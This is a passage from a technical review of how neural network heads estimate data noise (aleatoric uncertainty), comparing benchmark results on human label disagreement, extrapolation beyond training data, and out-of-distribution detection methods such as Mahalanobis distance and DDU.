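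The human labels come from ImageNet-ReaL and CIFAR-10H, two projects that asked several people to relabel existing test images. On ImageNet, nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of these labels. The exception was a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the embeddings vary. Its scores were unrelated to human disagreement. The next table shows how the heads and the baseline ranked among the methods in the conference version of the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues.

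| Method | Place on ImageNet (of 18) | Place on CIFAR-10 (of 19) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness head | 5 | 1 |
| Kendall and Gal's heteroscedastic classifier | 4 | 9 |
| Heteroscedastic classifier, correlated noise on logits | 11 | 4 |
| Heteroscedastic classifier, noise on embedding (HET-XL) | 10 | 15 |
| Loss head | 14 | 3 |
| Ordinary classifier | 12 | 11 |

As a group, the heads have no clear lead over the ordinary classifier. The loss head did worse than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet and was among the best on CIFAR-10, while HET-XL did the reverse. Only the correctness head was well ahead on both datasets. Kendall and Gal's classifier also beat the ordinary classifier on both, but in this benchmark it averages 30 runs with randomly chosen units switched off. That averaging alone, without predicted noise, came sixth on ImageNet and tenth on CIFAR-10, so the predicted variance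 may have contributed little. The benchmark also favours the heteroscedastic classifiers over the loss and correctness heads, because it reports the best of up to fourteen scores for each heteroscedastic classifier and has only one score for each loss or correctness head.

Correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 are modest. If the score and the label entropy were jointly normal, the score would put two photos in the right order about 63% to 66% of the time. This is a rough guide, because many photos have unanimous labels and tie at an entropy of zero.

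Ties also mean that even a perfect estimate could not reach a correlation of 1. If a share $u$ of the photos tie at zero and the estimate gives each of them a different score, the highest possible rank correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - u^3}$$

The limit is 0.94 if the votes are unanimous for half of the photos and 0.70 if they are unanimous for 80%. Chance variation in the votes lowers it further. Mucsányi and colleagues say the highest achievable value for these labels is unknown, but they take the consistent differences between methods as a sign of room for improvement.

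A more serious problem is that disagreement among human labelers correlates with the network's own errors. Mucsányi and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human label distribution and the network's prediction, which is the part of the pointwise risk that a better model could remove. On ImageNet, this divergence had a rank correlation of 0.45 to 0.52 with human label entropy for all twelve methods they tested this way. A score that measured only the network's error would therefore match human disagreement about as well as the best methods do.

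Most of the scores track this divergence much more closely than they track human disagreement, with rank correlations of 0.8 or higher on ImageNet. Part of this correlation is automatic, because when everyone agrees on a label, the divergence equals the loss on that label, which is small whenever the network is confident and right. Even so, a correlation of about 0.4 with human labels cannot show that a score measures noise specifically.

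### Different labels, different winners

Mucsányi and colleagues ranked all combinations of methods and scores on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, then compared the two rankings. For human disagreement, the rank correlation was 0.084 in one version of the paper and 0.013 in the conference version, so the order on one dataset barely predicts the order on the other. Of the thirteen measures they compared, human disagreement had the least stable ranking. For detecting errors, measured by AUROC, the correlation was about 0.5.

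One reason may be that the two labelling projects followed different procedures. On ImageNet-ReaL, a photo can receive several labels, or none if no class fits. A photo of a dog with a tennis ball might get both labels, which would give it high entropy even though nobody doubts what it shows. Mucsányi and colleagues think the labelling procedure also explains why networks whose methods matched human disagreement well tended to be more accurate on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

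A score can correlate well with label disagreement by detecting whether there is any disagreement, or by also distinguishing slight disagreement from strong. Mucsányi and colleagues ran a simpler test, which checks only whether a score separates images with unanimous labels from the rest. On CIFAR-10, the methods ranked in the same order on this test as on the rank correlation, except for one method, so the correlation there may mostly measure the ability to detect any disagreement. On ImageNet, the order changed considerably.

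The correctness head may succeed on CIFAR-10 because predicting the network's errors there amounts to finding ambiguous photos. The network makes few mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, and Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that whether it is right depends mainly on ambiguity. On ImageNet, the network makes more mistakes, and more of them may come from gaps in what it has learned.

The loss head's poor result on ImageNet may also depend on how it was trained. It used squared error and was trained together with the backbone, a setup in which Kirchhof and colleagues found that the two heads harm each other. The benchmark did not include a loss head on a frozen network. Most methods on ImageNet score within 0.09 of each other, so small differences in training could be enough to change their order.

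Labellers can disagree because they lack knowledge. Two people who cannot tell a partridge from a ruffed grouse may label a sharp photo differently, while an ornithologist would have no doubt. Their disagreement is epistemic for them, but it is noise for a network trained on labels from similar people, because more labels of the same kind would not remove it. However, these networks were trained on labels from earlier projects, so the noise in those labels can differ from the disagreement in the new votes. Labellers can also agree on a wrong answer, in which case the measured noise is zero.

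### Noise estimates that fall as the training set grows

A true measure of noise in the test images should not depend on how many images the network trained on. Mucsányi and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and averaged the estimated noise over the same test set. They estimated the noise as the average entropy of the individual draws, a common measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

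| Share of training set | Kendall and Gal's classifier | Correlated noise on logits | Noise on embedding (HET-XL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.184 | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| 100% | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.079 |

All three estimates fell by more than half as the training set grew tenfold. The photos' ambiguity had not changed, so much of each estimate at 10% of the data must have reflected what the network had not yet learned. A network trained on little data should predict less extreme probabilities, and these can have the same entropy as the probabilities predicted for an ambiguous photo.

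For Kendall and Gal's classifier, the average noise estimate barely changed between 50% and 100% of the training data. The estimate could have been approaching the true noise, or it could equally have become too low, since a network that memorises its training labels tends to be overconfident. The averages alone are not enough to tell which.

### Ambiguous and degraded photos

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether their loss head, trained on the frozen embeddings of a vision transformer, responds to ambiguity. They used new human labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and counted an image as ambiguous if annotators gave it several labels or none. They had trained the head on ImageNet-21k, which covers the same classes, but not on these images or any record of disagreement about them.

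The head predicted a higher loss for an ambiguous image than for a clear one in about 70% of pairs (AUROC 0.701), so it learned something about ambiguity from training images with ordinary labels. However, there is no comparison with class entropy on the same test, and predicted loss and class entropy were almost equally good at finding errors on ImageNet-21k.

The same doubts apply here as in the benchmark. The head was trained to rank losses, and networks also often make mistakes on ambiguous images. A head that predicts loss moderately well would be expected to reach an AUROC of 0.701 whether or not it can separate noise from the network's errors. Kirchhof and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as what remains when an expert makes the prediction, and give a human annotator as an example. But an ordinary annotator may be far from an expert at telling apart similar breeds or models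 of car.

In a second test, Kirchhof and colleagues took photos of birds, cars and products for sale from datasets the head had not trained on, then blurred them, covered parts with grey boxes, zoomed in strongly or added random noise to the pixels. Each kind of damage raised the predicted losses, and stronger damage raised them further. In one respect this is better evidence than a correlation, because the subject of each photo stays the same and only its quality changes.

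But damage also makes a photo unfamiliar. The network had not trained on photos with blur, grey boxes or added noise, so it could predict poorly on them even where a person would still recognise the object easily. The rise under zooming, however, is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity, because training included random crops covering as little as 8% of a photo. This also means the head had many chances to learn that close crops have a high loss, so the zooming result is weaker evidence about whether it recognises kinds of missing information that it has not trained on.

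The head's scores were not generally higher on new datasets than on its training data, which is evidence against unfamiliarity as a complete explanation. But a new species of bird is unfamiliar in a different way from a photo covered in random dots, and a network may process one better than the other.

Kirchhof and colleagues treat image damage as a way to add aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues use light damage to add epistemic uncertainty. In some analyses, Mucsányi and colleagues keep the human labels of the undamaged photos, assuming that people would still vote the same way. They do this only for the two mildest levels of damage, because stronger damage could change the votes. If the assumption is correct, an estimate of data noise alone should barely change on lightly damaged photos, and a head whose estimate rises is detecting a weakness of the network.

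Human labels for the damaged photos would show which interpretation is right at each level of damage. If people disagree more as the blur increases, the rise in predicted loss is at least partly due to noise. Without such labels, the experiment shows that predicted loss changes in the right direction as damage increases, but not whether it changes by the right amount.

### Known noise in regression

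Regression allows a stricter test because an experimenter can set the noise variance and compare it with the predicted variance. Such tests mostly use artificial data. Mucsányi and colleagues limited their benchmark to classification because the only larger datasets they knew of with measured noise were the two labelled by several people.

In an early test on an artificial curve, the intervals from Nix and Weigend's network contained slightly too few of the new targets. If every predicted standard deviation were off by the same factor, this shortfall would mean they were about 3% to 4% too small. A variance head can therefore get the overall scale of varying noise nearly right on a simple curve. The test could still miss larger errors that cancel because the predicted variance is too high in some places and too low in others.

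In the depth experiment by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, the fitted variance was too high by a nearly constant amount, so it followed changes in the added noise almost exactly. The noise was equally strong for all labels in each run, so the experiment does not test whether a head can identify the noisier inputs.

When the network's error varies between inputs, as it did for the laser recording and for the ensemble of Jiménez and colleagues, the variance head's estimate can also be high for inputs where the data noise is low. A variance head thus recovers known noise well if the predicted mean is accurate, but can be wrong by a large factor if it is not.

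Noise can also enter through the inputs, for example when a thermometer reading goes into the network with a measurement error. The variance head still reports uncertainty in the output, so the two are not directly comparable. *DeepUQ* (2024), which tests ensembles of ten variance-head networks alongside another method, deals with this by converting the input noise into output noise. For a smooth function $f$ and small noise, the conversion is

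$$\sigma_y \approx |f'(x)|\,\sigma_x$$

If the curve has a slope of 2 and the input noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the output noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The same input noise produces more output noise where the curve is steeper, so a good variance head should predict more noise there. *DeepUQ* combines the ten networks' estimates by averaging their predicted variances and taking the square root.

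Knowing the noise is of limited use if the test does not compare it with the prediction number by number. Schodt, Merritt and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks*, generated data from a straight line, $y = x + 1$, with noise of variance

$$\sigma^2(x) = \left[0.1 + 0.2\sin\left(2\pi x - \tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)\right]^2$$

The standard deviation of the noise is 0.1 at $x = 0$, falls to zero at $x = 1/6$ and reaches 0.3 at $x = 1/2$. This data is suitable for testing the variance head because the mean is easy to learn but the variance is hard. Schodt and colleagues compared a variance output with a design that puts all the uncertainty into the spread of the network's weights. They judged both by training loss and by looking at plots.

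The loss mixes errors in the mean with errors in the variance. Compared with a perfect prediction, the average Gaussian NLL at one input is higher by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma^2 + b^2}{v} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\right]$$

where $b$ is the error of the mean and $v$ the predicted variance. Doubling the variance while the mean is exact costs 0.097. A correct variance with a mean that is off by 0.44 standard deviations costs the same. Two networks can therefore have equal losses although only one of them has recovered the noise. Comparing $v$ with $\sigma^2$ directly avoids this problem and takes no extra data.

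*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) states that all the noise estimates it compares accurately capture the uncertainty within the range of the training data. This statement describes curves in a plot, and the paper gives no measured error for the estimated noise in that range.

Some tests on real data measure only whether the estimate reacts to added noise. *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (2024) uses a network to predict the radiation dose in a patient's body and to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Adding noise to the inputs changed the distribution of the aleatoric estimates about ten times as much as that of the epistemic ones, by an entropy-based measure. This difference is expected, but the measure compares the shapes of distributions, so it does not show whether the predicted noise increased by the right amount. Noisy inputs may also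 be unfamiliar to the network, as damaged photos are.

Physical measurements could provide a more realistic test with exact answers. In the fusion study by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated spectra consist of photon counts, whose variance roughly equals their mean. Suppose a channel receives 100 photons on average but the detector catches only 10% of them. The count then averages 10, with a variance of 10. Dividing by 0.1 to correct for the missing photons restores the average to 100 but raises the variance to 1,000, compared with 100 for a perfect detector. Anyone with the simulator could calculate each channel's variance this way and check the head's estimate against it.

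Zhang and colleagues instead judged the variance head by the plasma temperature their search found. Predicting a single variance for the whole spectrum gave a typical error of 88 eV, close to the 84 eV with one variance per channel. A single variance cannot match the noise in both the clean middle of the spectrum and its noisy edges, but it still gave almost 80% of the per-channel version's improvement over squared error. A better temperature estimate is therefore weak evidence that the predicted variances match the noise in each channel.

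## Why a noise estimate need not rise on unfamiliar inputs

A simple argument supports Kendall and Gal's claim that aleatoric uncertainty cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. During training, the loss pulls a variance head towards the average squared residual at the training inputs. Other kinds of input contribute nothing to the loss, so training does not determine the head's output for them. That output depends on how the network extrapolates from the function it has learned.

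### Past the edge of the data

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. With a single input, such a network computes a series of connected straight segments. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the curve $y = x^2$ between −3 and 3 and examined their predictions outside that range. With ReLU units, the last straight segment continued indefinitely, following roughly $6x - 9$ on the right. With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the prediction flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

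More data from the same range improves the fit only within that range. In a ReLU network with 12 hidden units, increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the network placed its bends better. A larger network can have more bends, but it still has a last linear piece with no data beyond it.

A variance head is an output of the same kind of network, so the same reasoning applies. Suppose the targets follow $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 3, with noise whose variance is $2^{-x}$, which falls from 1 at $x = 0$ to 0.125 at $x = 3$. The log variance is linear in $x$, so a ReLU network that outputs log variance can fit it exactly. If the network fits the data well and extends both the mean and the log variance in straight lines beyond the data, it predicts the following.

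| $x$ | True mean | Predicted mean | Predicted variance | Error in predicted standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (edge of the data) | 9 | 9 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 0.063 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 0.031 | 23 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 0.016 | 72 |

The predicted variance is lowest where the error is largest. A million more measurements between 0 and 3 would not correct this, because they would only make the estimated slope of the log variance more precise, and with it the prediction of 0.016 at $x = 6$.

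If the noise had instead doubled with each unit, the same network would predict a variance of 64 at $x = 6$, and the error of 9 would be only 1.1 standard deviations. The head would then appear to be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although it would have no more information about them than before.

Even when noise grows towards the edge of the data, the noise estimate may not rise beyond it. Detlefsen and colleagues fitted a mean and a variance to a wavy curve on inputs from 0 to 10, where the standard deviation of the noise grew from 0.3 to about 3. The mean was almost perfect in that range and poor outside it, but the predicted variance did not increase outside it. On the same task, *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) reports that a standard variational method also extrapolated wrongly. The remedy was to add artificial inputs from outside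 the data during training, so that the loss applied there too.

Schodt and colleagues found a similar failure in small Bayesian networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They compared a network with a variance output to one that represented all its uncertainty in the weights. They trained both on inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and also tested them outside this range. With four hidden units, the network with the variance output predicted far too little uncertainty outside the range, while the other predicted a lot. With 128 units, the two looked similar in plots, though the network without the variance output still had a lower loss outside the range. With 1,024 units, they performed about equally.

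This is weaker evidence for the extrapolation argument than it appears, because the four-unit network also got the variance wrong inside the training range. It may have been too small to fit two outputs. The rival method's uncertainty also rises partly because a weight with variance $s^2$ turns an input $x$ into an output with variance $s^2x^2$, which is 16 times larger at $x = 2$ than at $x = 0.5$. That contribution grows with distance from zero, wherever the training data lie.

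### Networks that fall back on an average

Image networks often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to approach a constant. This constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which for the Gaussian NLL is the mean and variance of all the training targets.

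The overall variance is usually much larger than the noise at any one input because it also includes the differences between inputs. In the example above, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 3, the overall variance is 7.6, of which noise contributes only 0.4. A network that fell back on this constant would predict 61 times the variance it predicts at the edge of the data. It would also predict a mean of 3 everywhere, so at $x = 6$ it would still be wrong by 12 standard deviations.

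Kang and colleagues found that the predicted variance rose when they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 photos. Their explanation is that the weights respond mainly to features like those of the training images. Unfamiliar images produce features that match these poorly and shrink from layer to layer, until the network's biases, which are constant, dominate the output. In the classifier and the squared-error network they examined, the output determined by the biases was close to the best constant prediction. They did not report the same check for a network trained on the Gaussian NLL.

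Kang and colleagues found an exception in a network that estimated age from faces. Its predictions moved towards the constant when they blurred the photos, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. With impulse noise, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predicted ages went up. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

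Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns by limiting their claim to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers (layers that keep features at a standard scale). But normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without it. A photo's many input dimensions may matter more.

Even where the variance does rise on an unfamiliar input, it may be approaching a value set by the training data rather than measuring noise in that input. The same tendency would be less useful in a loss head. A loss head trained with squared error would move toward its best constant, the average training loss, so an unfamiliar photo would get a middling score, below those of difficult but familiar photos.

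### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

The argument so far assumes that an unfamiliar input reaches the head as something new, which may not be true. A head $h$ on the embedding $\phi(x)$ sees only the embedding, so for any two inputs

$$\phi(x') = \phi(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad h(\phi(x')) = h(\phi(x))$$

If the backbone gives a pangolin the same embedding as an ordinary dog, a variance head or loss head must give both the same score. Representation collapse, the loss of details that the network's predictions don't need, makes such overlap more likely.

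A linear variance head computes one weighted sum of the features, so it gives a familiar and an unfamiliar input the same noise estimate whenever their sums are equal, even if their embeddings differ.

How often a noise estimate fails to rise on unfamiliar inputs depends on the network and the task. In the molecule test by Jordahn and colleagues, the AUROC for spotting unfamiliar molecules by their variance ranged from 0.40 to 0.97 across training methods and chemical properties. An AUROC of 0.40 means the familiar molecules tended to have the higher variance, but that score varied so much between three training runs that it could be chance.

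### The dataset-shift experiment of 2017

To test their claim, Kendall and Gal trained depth networks on Make3D (outdoor scenes) and segmentation networks on CamVid (road scenes), then tested both on the indoor photos of NYUv2. They repeated the training with a half and a quarter of each dataset. They estimated model uncertainty from 50 runs of the network, each with randomly chosen units switched off.

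The table gives averages over all pixels. For depth, the predicted noise is the output of the variance head. For segmentation, the predicted noise is class entropy, and the model uncertainty is the variance of the logits, in thousandths. The scales differ between columns and tasks, so only changes within the same column and task are meaningful.

| Task and training data | Test data | Predicted noise | Model uncertainty |
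| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth, quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth, half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Depth, all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth, quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth, all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Segmentation, quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Segmentation, half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| Segmentation, all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
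| Segmentation, quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Segmentation, all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

In the depth experiments, predicted noise fell on indoor photos by 5% for the network trained on all of Make3D and by 23% for the one trained on a quarter of it, while model uncertainty rose by 75% and 94%, respectively. The lower noise estimates could be correct, because Kendall and Gal found that predicted noise was higher for distant points, and a room has fewer of those than a street.

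Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set, but in their segmentation results the average entropy more than doubled in both comparisons. Such a rise would occur if class probabilities drifted towards the overall class frequencies, as Kang and colleagues describe. Model uncertainty still rose far more, by a factor of nearly 9 for the network trained on all of CamVid. The experiment therefore supports the weaker claim that noise estimates respond less, and less predictably, to a change of dataset than model uncertainty does.

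### When a low estimate is correct

Corrupting a photo adds real noise if the damage destroys information that the answer depends on, so a good noise estimate should rise. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can when training includes similar damage. The network estimated the brightness of a spot in small artificial images and was trained on images with background noise at levels from 1 to 2,048. On test images, the predicted noise generally rose with the background noise, apart from an unexplained high value at the lowest level, while model uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

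Images with no spot made up half of the training set. They had high predicted noise and low model uncertainty, as expected for inputs that are familiar but hard to read. For random black and white pixels, which did not occur in training, Ancell and colleagues report only the model uncertainty, so their results do not show whether the noise output responds to a new kind of damage. The age network's response to impulse noise is a reason to doubt that it does.

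Inputs from another dataset, such as an image of a house number given to an animal classifier, may have no correct noise level, so the estimate can rise or fall.

A noise estimate need not rise for a sharp photo of a pangolin, even if the network was never trained on pangolins. Everyone who knows pangolins would give the photo the same label, so its noise is zero. A higher estimate would reflect the model's unfamiliarity with pangolins rather than noise in the data. Someone who avoids noisy photos when choosing which to label would then skip the pangolins, although the network would learn most from those labels. Similarly, if the noise on the curve keeps halving beyond $x = 3$, the predicted variance of 0.016 at $x = 6$ is correct.

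However, neither kind of head is trained on noise alone. A variance head's target is $\sigma^2 + b^2$, which at $x = 6$ is $0.016 + 81$, about 5,000 times the predicted value, so the output is a very poor estimate of the network's squared error. A low error estimate from a correctness head is even harder to defend, because none of the available answers is right for a pangolin, so the chance of an error is 1.

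Detlefsen and colleagues want the variance to cover both noise and ignorance, so they regard a low value outside the data as a fault and correct it by design:

$$v(x) = (1 - \nu(\delta))\,v_{\text{head}}(x) + \nu(\delta)\,\eta$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest of several points that represent the training data, $\nu$ rises from 0 to 1 with that distance, and $\eta$ is a variance fixed in advance. Far from the data, the formula returns $\eta$ instead of the learned variance, so the rise in estimated variance comes entirely from the distance term.

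### Inputs altered by an adversary

Someone who knows the network's weights can look for changes to an input that lower its predicted variance. The simplest method moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction reduces the variance:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x v(x)\right)$$

A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If changing each value lowers the log variance by 0.00001, the changes together lower it by 1.5 and cut the predicted variance by a factor of 4.5. The Gaussian NLL does not penalise this sensitivity, because it depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs.

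Kang and colleagues tested a related attack that changed the pixels of handwritten digits to increase a classifier's loss. The altered digits were less like the training data than the originals, but the predictions moved away from the cautious constant, and the features grew in every layer. A deliberate change can therefore reverse the usual drift towards caution. The result is only indirect evidence about noise estimates, because the network had no variance head and the attack was designed to cause errors, not to lower the predicted uncertainty.

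## Out-of-distribution detection: the heads against class entropy and embedding geometry

Judging how weak a noise estimate is at detecting unfamiliar inputs requires comparing it with other scores on the same inputs. The usual alternatives need only a classifier. Some use its class probabilities, and others measure how far an input's embedding is from those of the training data.

### Scores from the class probabilities

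The simplest detector rejects any input whose class entropy is above a threshold. A similar detector rejects inputs whose top class probability is too low. With two classes, both rank inputs in the same order, but with more classes the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95, although the top probability is the same.

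A single network's entropy can be low for an unfamiliar photo because of chance differences in training. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues explain this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* using an ensemble. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged probabilities is the average entropy of its members plus a term for their disagreement. Suppose one network is 99% sure that a pangolin is a dog and another is 99% sure that it is a wolf. Their average gives even odds, with an entropy of 0.69. A blurred photo for which both networks give even odds has the same ensemble entropy. But each network alone gives the pangolin an entropy of only 0.06, so someone who had trained just one of them would consider its prediction for the pangolin much more certain than its prediction for the blurred photo.

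If two photos have the same total entropy but the ensemble disagrees more about one of them, at least one member must give that photo lower entropy than the other. A single network's entropy can therefore mislead where disagreement is a good sign of unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues found that entropy on the same unfamiliar images was low, middling or high depending on the network.

### Distances in embedding space

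Embeddings of one class usually vary more in some directions than in others, and Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. The training images supply a mean embedding $m_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $S$, which describes the spread around those means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that spread:

$$d(x) = \min_c\ (\phi(x) - m_c)^\top S^{-1} (\phi(x) - m_c)$$

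For example, an embedding might have two features, with dogs centred on (0, 0) and wolves on (6, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance from a point to a class centre is the squared difference in each feature divided by that feature's variance, summed over both features.

| Photo | Embedding | Straight-line distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Class entropy |
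| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical dog | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Blurred dog | (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Pangolin | (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 0.06 |

The entropies are calculated on the assumption that dogs and wolves are equally common and normally distributed. In straight-line distance, the pangolin is closer to the dogs than the blurred dog is. But it lies four standard deviations away along a feature that hardly varies in the training data, so its Mahalanobis distance is much larger. That feature does not help tell dogs from wolves, so it does not affect the class probabilities, and the pangolin gets the same entropy as a typical dog.

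The version that Mucsányi and colleagues tested measures the distance at several layers of the network. Before each measurement, it shifts the pixels slightly to bring the input closer to a class mean, which is supposed to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A logistic regression then sets the weight of each layer. It has to be trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the user must already have examples of what the detector should find.

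A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's embedding to the $k$-th closest training embedding. It does not assume that each class forms a single elliptical cloud. With $k = 1$, one odd training photo could make a whole region look familiar, and a larger $k$ avoids this. The method requires no fitting, but it does require storing the training embeddings and searching them for every new input. Some versions use the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and so ignores their length.

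### Spectral normalisation and the DDU density

None of these distances can detect an unfamiliar input if the backbone maps it to the same embedding as a familiar one. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, is designed to prevent such overlap during training.

A weight matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most its largest singular value. Spectral normalisation rescales the matrix to keep this value below a chosen limit. On its own, this stops a layer from exaggerating differences but not from erasing them. For that, DDU relies on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block computes $x + g(x)$, and $g$ stretches differences by a factor of at most $c < 1$, then

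$$(1-c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert x + g(x) - x' - g(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

With $c = 0.5$, one block maps two inputs at a distance of 1 to outputs between 0.5 and 1.5 apart. After ten such blocks, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.001, so the formal guarantee is weak for a deep network, though actual distances may shrink far less. The guarantee also concerns distances between raw pixels, which are a poor measure of whether two photos show the same kind of animal.

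After training, DDU fits a normal distribution to the embeddings of each class and adds them up, weighting each by the class's share $\pi_c$ of the training data:

$$q(x) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}\left(\phi(x);\, m_c, S_c\right)$$

DDU's uncertainty score is $-\log q(x)$. Unlike the Mahalanobis method, DDU gives each class its own covariance matrix $S_c$, uses only the embedding before the output layer, and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

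How well density separates unfamiliar inputs from training data seems to depend on the network's architecture. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothes. For LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections, the densities of digits and clothes overlapped. A residual network with spectral normalisation separated them.

### Corrupted photos

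In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, half of the photos are clean and half have artificial damage at the second of five levels. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis method was the best of the 18 methods at telling them apart, and DDU was the worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. Both methods use embeddings. The loss head, the correctness head, the three heteroscedastic classifiers and the ordinary classifier ranked between them.

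These are hard tests, because lightly damaged photos still look much like clean ones. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.675 would mean damage raised the average score by 0.64 standard deviations. Two clean photos would often differ in difficulty by more than that.

The Mahalanobis method also had an unfair advantage, because its logistic regression was trained on the same kinds of damage at the same severity, and no other method was trained on any damage. At the third severity level, deep ensembles overtook it, as did shallow ensembles, which attach several output heads to one backbone. At the fourth and fifth levels, it did worse than the ordinary classifier. All the methods, including the heads, improved as the damage grew stronger, but the Mahalanobis method improved least.

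On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis method was again far ahead at the second level. Its lead also shrank as the damage increased, though perhaps only because it approached a perfect score first. The other methods ranked differently on the two datasets. Across all combinations of methods and scores, the OOD rankings on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.37.

It is not clear why DDU did so badly on ImageNet. One possible cause is its use of a separate covariance matrix for each class. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 features, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photos per class. The photos of one class therefore do not vary in some directions, and the matrix has no inverse unless a small constant is added to its diagonal. Shin and Kim, who studied distances for finding errors, report that separate covariance matrices did worse than a shared one on convolutional networks, where extreme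 values are more common than in a normal distribution. But Mukhoti and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and got better OOD results with separate matrices than with a shared one.

The training may have mattered more. Mucsányi and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained without spectral normalisation, and 50 more epochs may not restore details its features had lost. Mukhoti and colleagues found that DDU beat class entropy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with every architecture they tried, so the method can work on this kind of input.

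For methods that make several predictions for each photo, Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the two parts of the total entropy: the aleatoric part, which is the average entropy of the predictions, and the epistemic part, which is their disagreement. On ImageNet, the aleatoric part almost always detected damaged photos better. If noise estimates were useless for OOD detection, disagreement should have been clearly better.

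The gap between the aleatoric part and disagreement depended on the method. With a Gaussian process output layer, which should become less certain far from the training data, the aleatoric part was clearly better. With predictions made by randomly switching off units, the two were about level for mild damage, and disagreement fell behind as the damage increased. Shallow ensembles had the best OOD results of all the methods that predict a distribution, but only with a well-chosen score. With the standard disagreement score, they did no better than the ordinary classifier.

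These results are less odd than they seem, because damaging a photo can add real noise and the two parts of the entropy tend to rank photos similarly.

Noise estimates therefore give a usable signal for detecting corrupted photos, and it gets stronger as the damage increases, so the claim that they are weak OOD detectors does not hold in general for such photos. A specialised detector reliably beats them only on damage similar to that in its training set. The signal is weak when the damage is slight; the entropy of the heteroscedastic classifier, for example, had an AUROC of only about 0.63 in that case.

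### Photos from other datasets

The output of the loss head that Kirchhof and colleagues trained on ImageNet-21k did not separate training photos from photos in datasets that the network had not trained on. The AUROC was 0.503 ± 0.004, which is chance. The head does respond to damage, since blurring a photo or covering part of it raises the output.

Kirchhof and colleagues regard it as a strength that unfamiliarity doesn't raise the head's output. They built the head for use on new datasets, where every photo is unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity raised the output, all photos would score high, and the ambiguous ones would be hard to pick out.

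Those datasets may not have been very unfamiliar. The 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k include many animals, plants and household objects, so a new collection of pet photos contains few new subjects. Kirchhof and colleagues also compared the head with class entropy only for finding errors, so entropy or an embedding distance might have been close to chance on the same photos. The result is good evidence that a loss head can completely fail to detect a change of dataset, but it doesn't show that another score would have detected it.

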